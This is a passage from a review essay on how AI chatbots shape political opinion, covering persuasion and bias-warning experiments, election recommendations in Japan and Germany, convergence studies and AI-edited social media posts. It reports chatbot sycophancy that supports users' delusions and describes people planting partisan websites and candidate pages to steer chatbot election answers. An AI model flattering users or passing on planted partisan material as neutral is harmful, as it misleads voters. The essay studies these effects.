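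Donald Trump had at various times taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues, so Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope (2019) could tell some Americans that he supported the liberal side of a policy question and others that he supported the conservative side. Many Republicans moved toward whichever position the researchers attributed to him. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump and people who knew little about politics moved most.

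A party leader's opposition may not stop a chatbot's arguments from persuading people. Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand (2023) gave 4,531 Americans arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues, and told some of them that their own party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite view. The leader's position often moved people more than the arguments did, but the arguments had about the same effect whether or not people were told that the leader disagreed.

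Suppose an argument raises support for a policy by 4 points and a leader's opposition lowers it by 6. If people ignore arguments that their leader rejects, support among those who receive both will fall by 6 points. If they take account of both, it will fall by 2. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand found the second pattern. The leader prevails in either case, but if the effects add up, a more persuasive source could outweigh the leader. A chatbot might do this on some issues, since conversations usually persuade more than short texts. None of the chatbot experiments described so far tested this by telling people that their leader disagreed.

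### Attacking the messenger

A leader can also attack the assistant instead of its arguments. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested what such attacks might achieve. The researchers recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each person discussed one of these beliefs with ChatGPT for three rounds. The researchers instructed the model to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without making up evidence.

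Before the conversation, a random quarter of participants saw no message about bias. Another quarter read that AI systems in general can be biased. The rest read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the other party, which meant left for Republicans and right for Democrats. Half of this last group also read about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Republicans read that he had donated $200,000 to help re-elect Biden and saw a photo of him with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and saw a photo of him with Trump. The donations and photos were real, so an opponent could use true facts to make the same company look hostile to either party.

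Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the shorter partisan warning and by 0.86 after the one that mentioned Altman. These warnings reduced persuasion by 23% and 28%, respectively, with a plausible range of 16% to 40% for the second figure. The general warning made no detectable difference, so people seem to have reacted to the idea that ChatGPT was on the other side rather than that it might be wrong.

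The 28% may understate how much the stronger warning weakened the conversation's effect, because DiGiuseppe and Robison calculated it from changes within each group and had no group that skipped the conversation. They chose people who had just expressed at least moderate agreement with a belief, and some of them would have given a lower rating the second time even without the conversation. If that accounted for 0.2 points of the fall in every group, the conversation itself would have lowered agreement by 1.00 point without a warning and 0.66 points with the stronger one, a reduction of 34%.

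The stronger warning also reduced the share of people who abandoned their belief altogether. The share who went from at least moderate agreement to none, or to the economists' position, was 34.4% without a message and 22.1% with the warning.

### What the transcripts revealed

People who distrust a source may ignore it to save effort, so DiGiuseppe and Robison checked whether participants who had read the warnings wrote less. They also had an AI model compare transcripts in pairs, picking the more argumentative participant in one round and the more dismissive one in another. They turned these choices into scores with the same kind of formula used to train reward models.

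People who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, with little sign of being more dismissive. The warning made them work harder, although an elite cue is supposed to spare people the work of thinking about an issue. Like Taber and Lodge's students, they looked for objections, but most of the persuasive effect remained. The transcripts cannot show that arguing back protected people's views, since the warning could have caused both the arguing and the resistance.

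The warning also worked on people whose belief went against their party's usual position, such as Republicans who favoured rent control, so participants were not simply defending their party's policies. It did not work detectably better on strong partisans or on people who intensely disliked the other party, although an experiment of this size could have missed moderate differences.

The warning also made people less willing to use ChatGPT to challenge their opinions in future. In Zaller's terms, an attack on an assistant can make people less likely to receive its arguments as well as less likely to accept them. An experiment with a single conversation measures only the drop in acceptance.

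No politician took part in this experiment. A warning from a trusted leader might have more effect than an anonymous paragraph in a survey, but people would usually hear it days or weeks before they opened the chatbot, and some would forget it. The warning's effect could also fade after the conversation. In Hovland and Weiss's experiment, the advantage of a trusted source had disappeared within four weeks.

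Attacks of this kind are already common. Trump has often called AI "woke", and Fox News quotes David Bozell, president of the conservative Media Research Center, saying that chatbots "can no longer be considered neutral and cannot be trusted". On the left, organisers have started a "QuitGPT" campaign. In the experiment, Republicans who saw no warning were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against them. The partisan warnings raised that suspicion in both parties and largely closed the gap between them.

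### Why did the models recommend Japan's Communists?

Assistants that search the web also depend on other people's accounts of politics. *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?* (Miyazaki and Hall, 2026) gives this dependence as the main explanation for an odd result from Japan's general election of February 2026. The prime minister had called the election at short notice, so voters had little time to compare 11 parties.

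During the last week of the campaign, Miyazaki and Hall sent 36,300 invented voter profiles to five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Each profile included a gender, a region and whether the voter lived in a city or the countryside. Nearly all also included an opinion on one of 12 issues. The researchers told the models to search the web and name one party.

When the profile contained no opinion, the models named the Communist Party in at most 7% of answers, and three of them named the Liberal Democrats, the governing conservative party, in 41% to 50%. A single left-leaning opinion could change these results completely. The table shows by how many percentage points five such opinions raised or lowered the share of answers recommending the Communists.

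| Voter's opinion | OpenAI GPT-4o Mini | OpenAI GPT-5 Mini | Google Gemini 2.5 Flash | xAI Grok 4.1 Fast, searching the web | xAI Grok 4.1 Fast, searching the web and X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban corporate donations | +34 | +85 | +88 | +98 | +100 |
| Keep the constitution as it is | +54 | +66 | +37 | +97 | +98 |
| Be cautious about an espionage law | +57 | +67 | +85 | +91 | +92 |
| End the sales tax on food | +5 | −7 | +6 | −2 | 0 |
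| Accept more foreign workers | +1 | −7 | +6 | −1 | 0 |

The last two rows show that the models sent some left-leaning voters to parties other than the Communists. For voters who welcomed foreign workers, four of the five models recommended the Liberal Democrats more often than the Communists. But the models seldom recommended two smaller left-wing parties, even though these held similar positions to the Communists on the constitution and nuclear power. Four newer models that Miyazaki and Hall tested in March, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, showed the same pattern.

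Miyazaki and Hall point to which sources the models could read. The Communist Party publishes a newspaper, *Akahata*, on a website open to everyone, including AI companies' software, while many large Japanese news organisations block that software to protect their copyright. The party's site was among the three most-cited sites for GPT-5 Mini and both versions of Grok. When the researchers asked models to sort web addresses into news media and public relations, the models reliably recognised national newspapers and broadcasters, but often classed *Akahata* as news too. That label is defensible, since *Akahata* prints news stories and signed editorials, but it hides the party's ownership of the paper.

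The explanation is plausible, but citations alone can't establish it. Party websites were the most-cited type of source in 42% of GPT-5 Mini's answers, while national newspapers were the most-cited type in 48% of answers from the version of Grok that searched only the web. If party sites were driving the recommendations, GPT-5 Mini should have favoured the Communists more, but across all 12 left-leaning opinions, the Communists' share rose by an average of about 53 points for GPT-5 Mini and 60 for Grok. Gemini almost never showed its sources, so its citations can't explain its behaviour. Letting Grok search X as well as the web lowered its Communist recommendations by only one point overall.

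Training may be part of the explanation. The Communist Party has opposed changes to the constitution for decades, so models may have learned to associate it with that position before they searched for anything. The prompt also required a single name, so a party that seemed only a slightly better match than its rivals could be named almost every time.

Models do not favour the left everywhere, either. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash the policy preferences of 6,022 German survey respondents. It recommended the far-right AfD about one and a half times as often as a standard method of matching voters to parties, and hardly ever recommended Die Linke or the BSW, two parties with left-wing economic policies. Most respondents would still have ended up with a party closer to their views by following its advice. A model can therefore be useful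 to most voters while giving some parties an unearned advantage.

### Partisan websites in American answers

*Akahata* belongs openly to a party, but some American websites that chatbots cite look like independent local newspapers and exist to promote one political side. In September 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested seven chatbots with questions based on recent stories from 12 such sites, six on the left and six on the right. According to Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026), 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one of these sites, and only one answer pointed out that a site was partisan. The share citing at least one ranged from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT.

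Those figures are weak evidence of how often ordinary users see such sites, because NewsGuard built its questions from the sites' own coverage. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) points out that NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem, since it sells reliability ratings for news sources. Left-leaning sites appeared in three times as many answers as right-leaning ones, but the analysts thought this might be because the left-leaning sites publish much more often.

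Reporters found similar cases using questions that voters might ask. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, asked ChatGPT which House candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and linked to the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, a site with 16 stories, all about McCann. The Beacon is one of ten sites that each promote a single Democrat in a competitive House race. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), ChatGPT cited at least one article from the network in 19 answers, about half of those tested. Nobody has established who runs the sites, and the Democrats' House campaign committee denied involvement. Google's products avoided promoting the sites, so a company can apparently do something about the problem.

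The right has had success too. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) describes Washington Post tests of how often chatbots cited the *Ballot Brief*, a website that one man built with AI to influence their election answers. ChatGPT cited it in 22% of its answers about the election and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%.

Candidates can do the same openly with their own websites. The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) describes Dustin Lloyd, who was running in a Democratic primary for Missouri's state legislature. A chatbot first recommended his opponent because of her focus on small businesses. Lloyd then published a question-and-answer page about himself, and the chatbot favoured him. Chatbots' answers vary by chance, so one answer before and one after don't prove that the page made the difference.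 But new text can reach a chatbot's answers quickly, in about 12 minutes when the company Caucus AI tested this with Wikipedia.

Voters who use a search engine instead also come across unreliable sites. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that when NPR and NewsGuard tested false stories from foreign propaganda, chatbots failed less often than search results and cited state-aligned media at mostly similar rates. But a search engine shows a list of links, so a reader can notice an unfamiliar name before opening one, while a chatbot combines its sources into a single answer in its own words.

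### Companies and governments

Developers decide how a model should handle the material it finds. Most large American developers say they want political neutrality but define it differently. Metaxa and Engler report that OpenAI mainly aims for "objectivity", while Meta wants its Llama models to explain both sides of contentious issues. Google restricted Gemini's answers about the 2024 elections in the United States and India, and has since moved toward giving both sides. These policies can conflict. Asked whether tax cuts pay for themselves, an assistant aiming for objectivity might report that most economists say no, while one aiming for balance might give each side a paragraph.

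Owners can also intervene directly. When an X user complained that Grok had been "manipulated by leftist indoctrination", Elon Musk replied that he was working on fixing it that week, and Grok's political answers have changed noticeably between releases. Other changes are harder to explain. Metaxa and Engler question models about the same topics every week. In September 2025, as Texas legislators debated restrictions on abortion medication, GPT-5 seemed to refuse more questions about abortion, but its behavior returned to normal a week later. They caution that the timing doesn't prove OpenAI was reacting to the debate.

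Governments can put pressure on all the companies at once. In July 2025, Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which told federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order covers only government purchases, but a company that wants federal contracts has a reason to adjust the model it sells to everyone, because maintaining a separate version costs money. The two requirements may also conflict. Metaxa and Engler cite research in which training models to be more truthful gave them a left-leaning bias, so a developer that corrected the bias might lose some accuracy.

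Political control goes much further in China. Metaxa and Engler cite research in which Chinese models such as DeepSeek refused about a third of questions on topics the government considers sensitive. *Do language models favor their home countries?* (2025) found that DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping more favourably than other models, especially in simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China. A government with this much influence over developers has less need to discredit an assistant.

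### A new opinion leader, or a channel for parties?

Like Katz and Lazarsfeld's opinion leaders, an assistant goes through more material than its users do and passes on a selection when they ask. Some chatbots also recommend candidates, McQue reported the day before the midterms in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). But the women in Decatur knew the people who advised them and could judge their motives. An assistant's user often can't tell whose material an answer draws on, and few people in Shin's survey trusted chatbots on politics.

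Whether assistants lead opinion or mainly carry parties' messages probably depends on the contest. In a presidential race, most voters already know where their party stands, and leaders can easily tell them to distrust a chatbot that disagrees. The bias-warning experiment suggests that this would reduce the chatbot's influence but not eliminate it. In a state legislative primary, voters can't rely on party labels, and journalists write little about the candidates. An assistant may have more influence there, but it has fewer independent sources, so much of its answer can come from a candidate's own website or a fake local newspaper.

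Material that a party feeds to an assistant is valuable because people think the assistant is neutral. A party that teaches its supporters to distrust ChatGPT therefore loses a way of reaching them, though it can still use ChatGPT to reach everyone else.

Clearer labels on sources would make planted material less effective. People in the bias-warning experiment became harder to persuade once they believed that ChatGPT favoured the other party. Many would presumably also discount an answer if they knew it came from a party newspaper or a site promoting one candidate. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026) also proposes that election commissions publish the parties' positions in a form that software can read. Assistants would then have a neutral source even where newspapers block them.

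## Do assistants pull people toward the same views?

Experiments on ordinary conversations show that assistants can move average opinion, but offer little evidence that they bring people's views closer together. In the largest of these experiments, the gap between Democrats and Republicans did not shrink. Some writers expect AI to bring opinion together, as network television once seemed to, because an assistant often gives people of different politics much the same answer.

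### Three networks and a few models

After a federal immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis, users of X asked Grok whether she had been trying to run him over. Grok answered that she had not, which many conservatives following the exchange did not want to hear. In *Pro-social media*, the journalist Dylan Matthews reports that Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers. He thinks the models are unlikely to give different answers about something as basic as what a picture shows, because companies train them on much the same text.

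Matthews argues that some media make people's pictures of the world more varied, while others make them more alike. The printing press made them more varied, partly because it let scholars compare many texts and see where they contradicted one another. Network television had the opposite effect. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the American television sets in use at dinner time showed one of three network newscasts. The three networks had little reason to differ, whereas a channel with dozens of rivals gains by being different. All three also relied heavily on politicians, diplomats and official spokesmen. Matthews expects assistants to have an effect similar to network television's because they behave in much the same way for everyone until a user gives them context.

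The philosopher Dan Williams built on this argument in March 2026 by saying which way opinions would move. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes his thesis that social media moved power from experts to the public, while language models "shift influence back towards expert opinion". Williams calls this "technocratising". His claim is separate from Matthews's, because assistants could move everyone toward the experts without narrowing their disagreements, or unite people around a view that experts reject.

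Matthews's main doubt is about sycophancy, because a chatbot that supports one user's delusions is no longer giving everyone the same picture. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) raises the same objection, citing reports of "AI psychosis". Matthews suspects this happens to a minority of users after very long conversations, and that the threat of large payouts to people harmed will push companies to prevent it. The Princeton audit offers some support for the idea that ordinary accounts still get a similar picture, because memory moved ChatGPT's election answers only slightly toward the user's party.

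Giving people similar answers does not necessarily make their opinions more similar. If everyone's views shift in the same direction by the same amount, people disagree as much as before. Users also choose their own questions, so two people with the same assistant may read about different aspects of an issue.

### Gerbner's heavy viewers

George Gerbner, a communication researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, looked for this kind of convergence among television viewers. In "Charting the Mainstream" (1982), Gerbner, Larry Gross, Michael Morgan and Nancy Signorielli used national surveys to compare Americans who called themselves liberal, moderate or conservative. Among people who watched little television, liberals and conservatives disagreed widely on subjects such as abortion, homosexuality and free speech for communists. Among heavy viewers they disagreed much less, mainly because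 liberals who watched a lot gave more conservative answers. On government spending, conservatives who watched a lot were closer to liberals. Gerbner's team called this "mainstreaming" and attributed it to the similar stories on every channel, in drama as well as news.

The surveys could not show that television was responsible. Heavy viewers were on average older, poorer and less educated than light viewers, and people with less education tend to hold views that fit the labels "liberal" and "conservative" less neatly, however much they watch. Paul Hirsch and Michael Hughes had already reanalysed the surveys behind Gerbner's earlier work, which linked heavy viewing to fear and mistrust. When they adjusted for several differences between viewers at once, most of the associations shrank or disappeared. Hirsch also found that people who never watched television were more fearful than light viewers,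 whereas Gerbner's theory predicts they would be less fearful.

Gerbner replied that a weak overall association could hide mainstreaming, because viewing might push some groups' answers up and others' down. This is possible, but Hirsch objected that a theory that can explain a rise, a fall or no change is very hard to refute. When Morgan and James Shanahan combined two decades of such research in 1997, they found an average correlation of about 0.09 between viewing and the outlook Gerbner expected. A correlation that size means television accounts for less than 1% of the variation in people's answers, even if the whole association is causal.

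### Burn-Murdoch's simulated users

In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, a Financial Times article of 28 March 2026, John Burn-Murdoch tested the convergence argument on the most widely used chatbots, using the Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey of Americans' political views. He found that every chatbot nudged people away from the most extreme positions. Grok pulled conversations toward the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek pulled them toward the centre-left by similar amounts.

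This analysis used language models in place of people. According to a critique published a week later in the online magazine UnHerd (2026), Burn-Murdoch created simulated users, gave half of them opinions taken from the survey and had them discuss political subjects with each chatbot. He calculated each user's final opinion as a weighted average of the user's first position (80%) and the chatbot's answer (20%).

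This formula largely determines the result. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 (far left) to 100 (far right), a user at 95 receives an answer at 60 and a user at 5 receives an answer at 40. The users move to 88 and 12, so the gap between them falls from 90 points to 76. The gap must shrink whenever the chatbot's two answers are closer together than the two users were. A user at either end of the scale can only move inward or stay put, whatever the chatbot writes.

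The analysis found that the chatbots' answers to hardliners were less extreme than the hardliners' own views. It did not measure anyone's opinion, so it doesn't show that average opinion shifted or that the spread of opinion shrank. People may also respond to a mild answer differently than the formula assumes. If a conservative at 80 reads an answer at 60 made up mostly of good arguments for the conservative side, the formula predicts that they will move to 76. A real reader might move to 85, since people who talked with agreeable chatbots in the experiments by Steve Rathje, Meryl Ye and colleagues became more extreme.

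UnHerd objects that the 20% weight has no basis in the research Burn-Murdoch cites for it, the British persuasion experiments by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues. The weight does imply a shift similar to the 9.4-point average in those experiments, since someone at 50 would move 10 points toward a chatbot arguing for 100. But those chatbots were instructed to persuade, unlike an assistant answering an ordinary question.

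The magazine also unfairly accuses Burn-Murdoch of ignoring sycophancy. He reports that the pull toward the centre remained after he allowed for sycophancy, even when the chatbots knew a user's leanings. He also allowed for partisans' preferences for different chatbots. Neither adjustment addresses the more basic objection that a simulated user may not change its mind as a person would.

### Discussing policy without an instruction to persuade

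*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) measured real people's opinions to find out whether assistants influence people in the same way as deliberative polls, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together to discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts. They then survey the participants again. The results suggest what the public would think if it had the time and information to consider an issue properly.

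*DeliberationBench* took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. Some concerned national policy, such as paying every adult $1,000 a month, and others concerned rules for chatbots. The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned three-quarters of them to discuss one group of proposals with one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. The rest talked with a chatbot about travel. Nobody told the models to argue for a side. Participants treated them as discussion partners, sending an average of 6.6 messages over ten minutes, and rated each proposal from 0 to 10 before and after.

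About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. The conversations tended to shift average support for a proposal in the same direction as a deliberative poll had. The travel conversations produced no such pattern. This shift in average opinion gives some support to Williams, since the polls exposed people to expert evidence. But participants in a deliberative poll also weigh their own values, so moving in the same direction as the poll is not the same as agreeing with experts.

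The polls and the conversations had different effects on disagreement, however. The table gives changes in points on the 0-to-10 scale.

| Measure of disagreement | Deliberative polls | Conversations with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of opinion (standard deviation) | −0.13 | +0.11 on national policy, +0.10 on chatbots |
| Gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican | −0.31 | +0.03 |

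The 0.03 change in the party gap could easily be due to chance. The rise in the spread of opinions was statistically significant when the researchers compared before and after, but the difference from the travel group fell just short of significance. The experiment therefore gives no sign of convergence and only weak evidence that people moved further apart.

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models' sycophancy may explain the contrast, since a chatbot is more likely than a stranger with opposing politics to tell people what they want to hear. The format could also explain it, because everyone in a deliberative poll reads the same briefing and hears other people's objections, while each chatbot user follows their own questions. The spread of answers can also increase harmlessly, as when some people who have never thought about a proposal answer 5, then move to 3 or 7 after discussing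 it. The experiment did not separate these explanations.

The six models had similar effects, which is the result that best fits Matthews's argument. Their effects differed significantly only on emissions targets, and that difference was no longer significant after an adjustment for the number of topics tested. But each model discussed each topic with only about 43 people, so the experiment could have missed moderate differences. Where different companies' models do push opinion in the same direction, having several of them would not balance out their influence.

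### The same slant for every reader

Daniel Karell, a sociologist at Yale, and three colleagues studied an even more routine use of AI, asking it about history. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026), they gave 1,912 Americans short accounts of the Seattle general strike of 1919 and of student protests in 1968 that led universities to create ethnic studies departments. Some read text from Wikipedia. Others read factually accurate summaries by GPT-4o, which the researchers had asked for a plain, liberal or conservative account. All participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate.

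| Account | Average opinion (1 = extremely conservative, 5 = extremely liberal) |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, plain request | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 |

The plain summary moved average opinion by a small amount, a tenth of a point, compared with Wikipedia. The evidence for this shift is thin, because the researchers found no significant effect when they looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately. Wikipedia is also not a neutral standard, so the difference could partly reflect how its editors described the events.

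Shu and colleagues did not report whether the spread of opinion changed, but their results for the framed summaries show that giving everyone the same text is not enough to make them agree. The liberal version moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by almost the same amount, between 0.18 and 0.21 points. Average opinion shifted while the groups stayed about as far apart, which is the pattern Alexander Coppock found for persuasion in general. The conservative version moved conservatives by 0.17 points and had no detectable effect on liberals, which would widen the gap between them.

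In *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026), Karell says the team deliberately chose obscure events. He would have expected no effect for the September 11 attacks, because many people already hold firm opinions about them. This fits Klapper's exception for new issues and suggests that a common slant matters most for subjects people first learn about from an assistant. Karell thinks small effects might accumulate over many questions, but nobody in this experiment read more than two summaries.

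### Chatbots, search engines and voter guides

People might also converge by learning the same facts, even if they draw different conclusions from them. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, by Lennart Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, tested this in randomised trials with 2,858 people. Participants rated true and false statements about four political issues, researched two of the issues with either a chatbot or a search engine, and then rated the statements again. The institute reports that belief in true statements rose and belief in false ones fell by almost exactly the same amount with either tool. This held for all four issues, even when the researchers told the chatbots to be more persuasive.

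These average shifts are in the direction Williams would predict. If the most misinformed people improved most, participants' beliefs would also have become more alike, but the trials compared only average knowledge, not its spread. The trials also found that assistants had no advantage over search. J. Benjamin Taylor and Richey reached a similar conclusion in *AI chatbots and political learning*, which reports two American experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no help and understood what they had read somewhat better than people who used Google, but the two tools otherwise had similar effects.

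Whether assistants pull people toward the same views may therefore depend on what they replace. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a crime statistic instead of searching for it will probably end up believing much the same thing as they would have after a search. The convergence argument is more plausible for someone who would otherwise have learned the statistic from an angry social media post, but these studies did not compare chatbots with social media feeds.

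Studies of AI voter guides can test whether people given the same facts make the same choices. A team including Stanford researchers built a chatbot that answered questions using Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan encyclopaedia of American elections, and tested it on 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas before the 2024 election. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) reports that its users became more willing to vote and felt more positive toward supporters of the opposing party. According to Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*, they also chose candidates who matched their policy preferences more closely than people who used their usual sources did.

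The first of these effects on attitudes is a fall in affective polarization. The closer match between voters and candidates doesn't mean that voters' views have converged, and it could even make voting more divided. If a liberal voter had planned to support a conservative out of habit and now picks a liberal, the votes of liberals and conservatives will differ more than before, although nobody's views on policy have changed. Few people would call that a harm, since voter guides are meant to help voters find candidates who share their views.

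A second guide had less effect on how people voted. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave Californians either a chatbot that drew on the state's official voter guide or the ordinary digital version of the guide, then asked them about three measures on the November 2024 ballot. The chatbot's users answered detailed questions better, but the study found no clear effect on turnout or on which way people voted. The results also show no sign of convergence among people using this common source.

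### When AI edits what people write to each other

AI can also influence people who never ask it anything, by rewriting what others post. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine models from five families to draft or polish social media posts on 13 contested topics while preserving the original meaning. They trained software to score each text's stance on its subject from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and compared the scores before and after editing.

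The edits changed the opinions in the posts, and different companies' models mostly changed them in the same direction. Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* that models made posts more favourable to gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and less favourable to the death penalty and atheism. The posts became less favourable to atheism even though the same models' answers were favourable to it when the researchers asked them directly. Auditors who only ask a model for its views could therefore miss how its edits change opinions.

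To see where such edits might lead, Tsirtsis and colleagues used a standard mathematical model of how opinions spread. At each step, a person's new opinion is a weighted average:

new opinion = *λ* × original opinion + (1 − *λ*) × average opinion in the posts they read

The weight *λ* measures stubbornness. Suppose *λ* is 0.3, two equal camps start at 30 and 70 on a 100-point scale, and AI moves every post a tenth of the way toward 80. The first round of editing raises the average opinion in posts from 50 to 53. Readers absorb some of that change and express their new opinions in their next posts, which the AI edits again. Average opinion eventually settles at about 55.7, so the total shift is 1.9 times the initial 3-point shift. The general formula for this multiplier is (1 − *λ*) / (*λ* + (1 − *λ*)(1 − *m*)), where *m* is the share of the original opinion that remains after editing (0.9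 here).

The effect on the gap depends on whose posts each camp reads. If each camp reads only its own side's posts, the camps in this example end at about 39.5 and 71.9, and the gap falls from 40 points to about 32. If everyone reads the same mix of posts, average opinion still rises to 55.7, but the gap is exactly as wide as it would have been without AI. Both results assume that editing pulls every post toward a single point. An editor that made each side's posts more emphatic could push the camps apart.

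The researchers also used the changes they had measured in edited posts to run simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users. When 60% of users had AI edit everything they wrote, average opinion eventually shifted by up to 8.9 times the average initial change from editing. Real users would have AI edit fewer of their posts and would get opinions from many other places, so the simulations are more a demonstration that small biases can build up than a forecast. The study found a common shift in the texts and a shift in average opinion in the simulations, but it didn't measure any real person's opinion. LinkedIn, the main example of a site offering such edits, has since withdrawn the feature.

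The common direction is also easy to change. X offers a button that asks Grok to explain a post, and xAI has published the instructions behind it. The researchers used these instructions to have Grok explain 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them. For the supporting posts, 35% of Grok's statements backed the post and 10% opposed it. For the opposing posts, most statements backed the post and 4% opposed it. When the researchers removed an instruction about "challenging mainstream narratives", the imbalance was no longer statistically significant. If removing one instruction can have this effect, the similarity among today's models depends partly on companies' choices, and any company could end it.

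### If the shared view is mistaken

Matthews admits that the consensus on network television was narrow and slanted. In 1961 the head of CBS, William Paley, fired the correspondent Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, activists who were challenging racial segregation on buses in the South. A few years later, Smith's opinions were acceptable on air. Until then, viewers probably would not have heard a much wider range of views by switching networks.

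When everyone relies on the same source, their mistakes no longer cancel out. If 11 people each have a 70% chance of answering a factual question correctly, and they make mistakes independently, a majority will be right about 92% of the time. If all 11 instead ask an assistant that is right 70% of the time and believe its answer, the majority will be right only 70% of the time. An assistant that is right 95% of the time would do better than the 11 people, so relying on it can still be sensible. But people would also disagree less, and disagreement often prompts them to check a claim. Participants in the conspiracy experiments did not seem to notice on their own when a chatbot misled them.

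Questions of value may have no correct answer, so the loss from people converging on the same views would be different. If assistants consistently present strikes or school curricula with a slight liberal slant, conservatives may meet fewer good arguments for their own position, and liberals may have less reason to think about why others disagree. People would also be less likely to hear minority opinions that later win wide support, as Smith's did.

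A company can correct a mistaken answer for all its users at once, which no one could do with a million printed books or an old television broadcast, but it can introduce an error just as quickly. Telling a model to be more sceptical of the consensus is not a reliable safeguard. X's instruction to challenge mainstream narratives made Grok more supportive of one side on abortion, rather than equally critical of both.

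## Which studies could settle the question? Lessons from television and social media

To find out whether assistants bring opinion together or drive it apart, researchers would have to follow users for months and compare them with similar people who do not use assistants. Nearly all the experiments so far have covered a single conversation. Research on social media and cable television offers models for longer studies and shows how they can mislead. On X, switching an algorithm on changed people's opinions, but switching it off did not change them back. A trial that only took assistants away could therefore find no effect even if starting to use one had changed people's views.

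### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X users could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed, which was the default, reordered those posts and added others. For *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recruited active American users that summer and paid them to keep to a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. About three-quarters of the final sample of 4,965 people had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so the team could study the effects of switching in both directions.

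Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became more conservative on current issues than those who stayed. Those who switched were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Across all the questions on policy and current events, opinion shifted by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the algorithm off had an effect of 0.02 standard deviations, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the other party.

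The accounts people followed seem to explain this. The algorithm showed conservative posts about 20% more often than the chronological feed did, and liberal posts only 3% more often. It showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations. People who switched to the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists, and would still see those activists' posts if they switched back. Gauthier and colleagues found that if these people had returned to the chronological feed, it would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

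Only about 1,200 people started on the chronological feed, so the estimate of 0.12 is imprecise, with a plausible range of 0.04 to 0.21. These people had also chosen that feed, and may have been easier to influence than other users. The difference between switching on and switching off remained after the team adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but personality could still have played a part.

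The sample was too small to be sure, but most of the shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats barely moved. If that is right, the algorithm widened the gap between the parties on these issues without making their supporters dislike each other more. A study of assistants would therefore have to measure both people's views on issues and their feelings about the other party.

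### Why Meta's experiments found so little

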